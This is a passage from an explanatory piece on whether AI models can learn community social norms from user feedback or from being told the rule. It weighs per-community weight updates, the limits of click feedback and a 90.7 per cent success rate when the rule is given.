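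*Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a set of rough notes by a self-described non-expert, suggests that developers could instead use feedback from users to continually adjust a small part of a model's weights. Each community would have its own version, and feedback from everyone would keep any version from endorsing something like terrorism. Nobody has tested this idea, and the author worries that it would push models towards majority opinion. Someone who objects to eating meat, for example, should be able to reason from that premise without the model constantly disputing it.

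Clicks also show only how a user feels about a reply, which may differ from what the people around that user would accept. For example, a user could give a thumbs-up to a reply that helps them jump a queue, but the other people in the queue can't rate it.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model about the new norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time when given the rule, which suggests that this would often work. But someone has to be able to state the rule, and the staff of a care home may not realise they have one until a newcomer breaks it.
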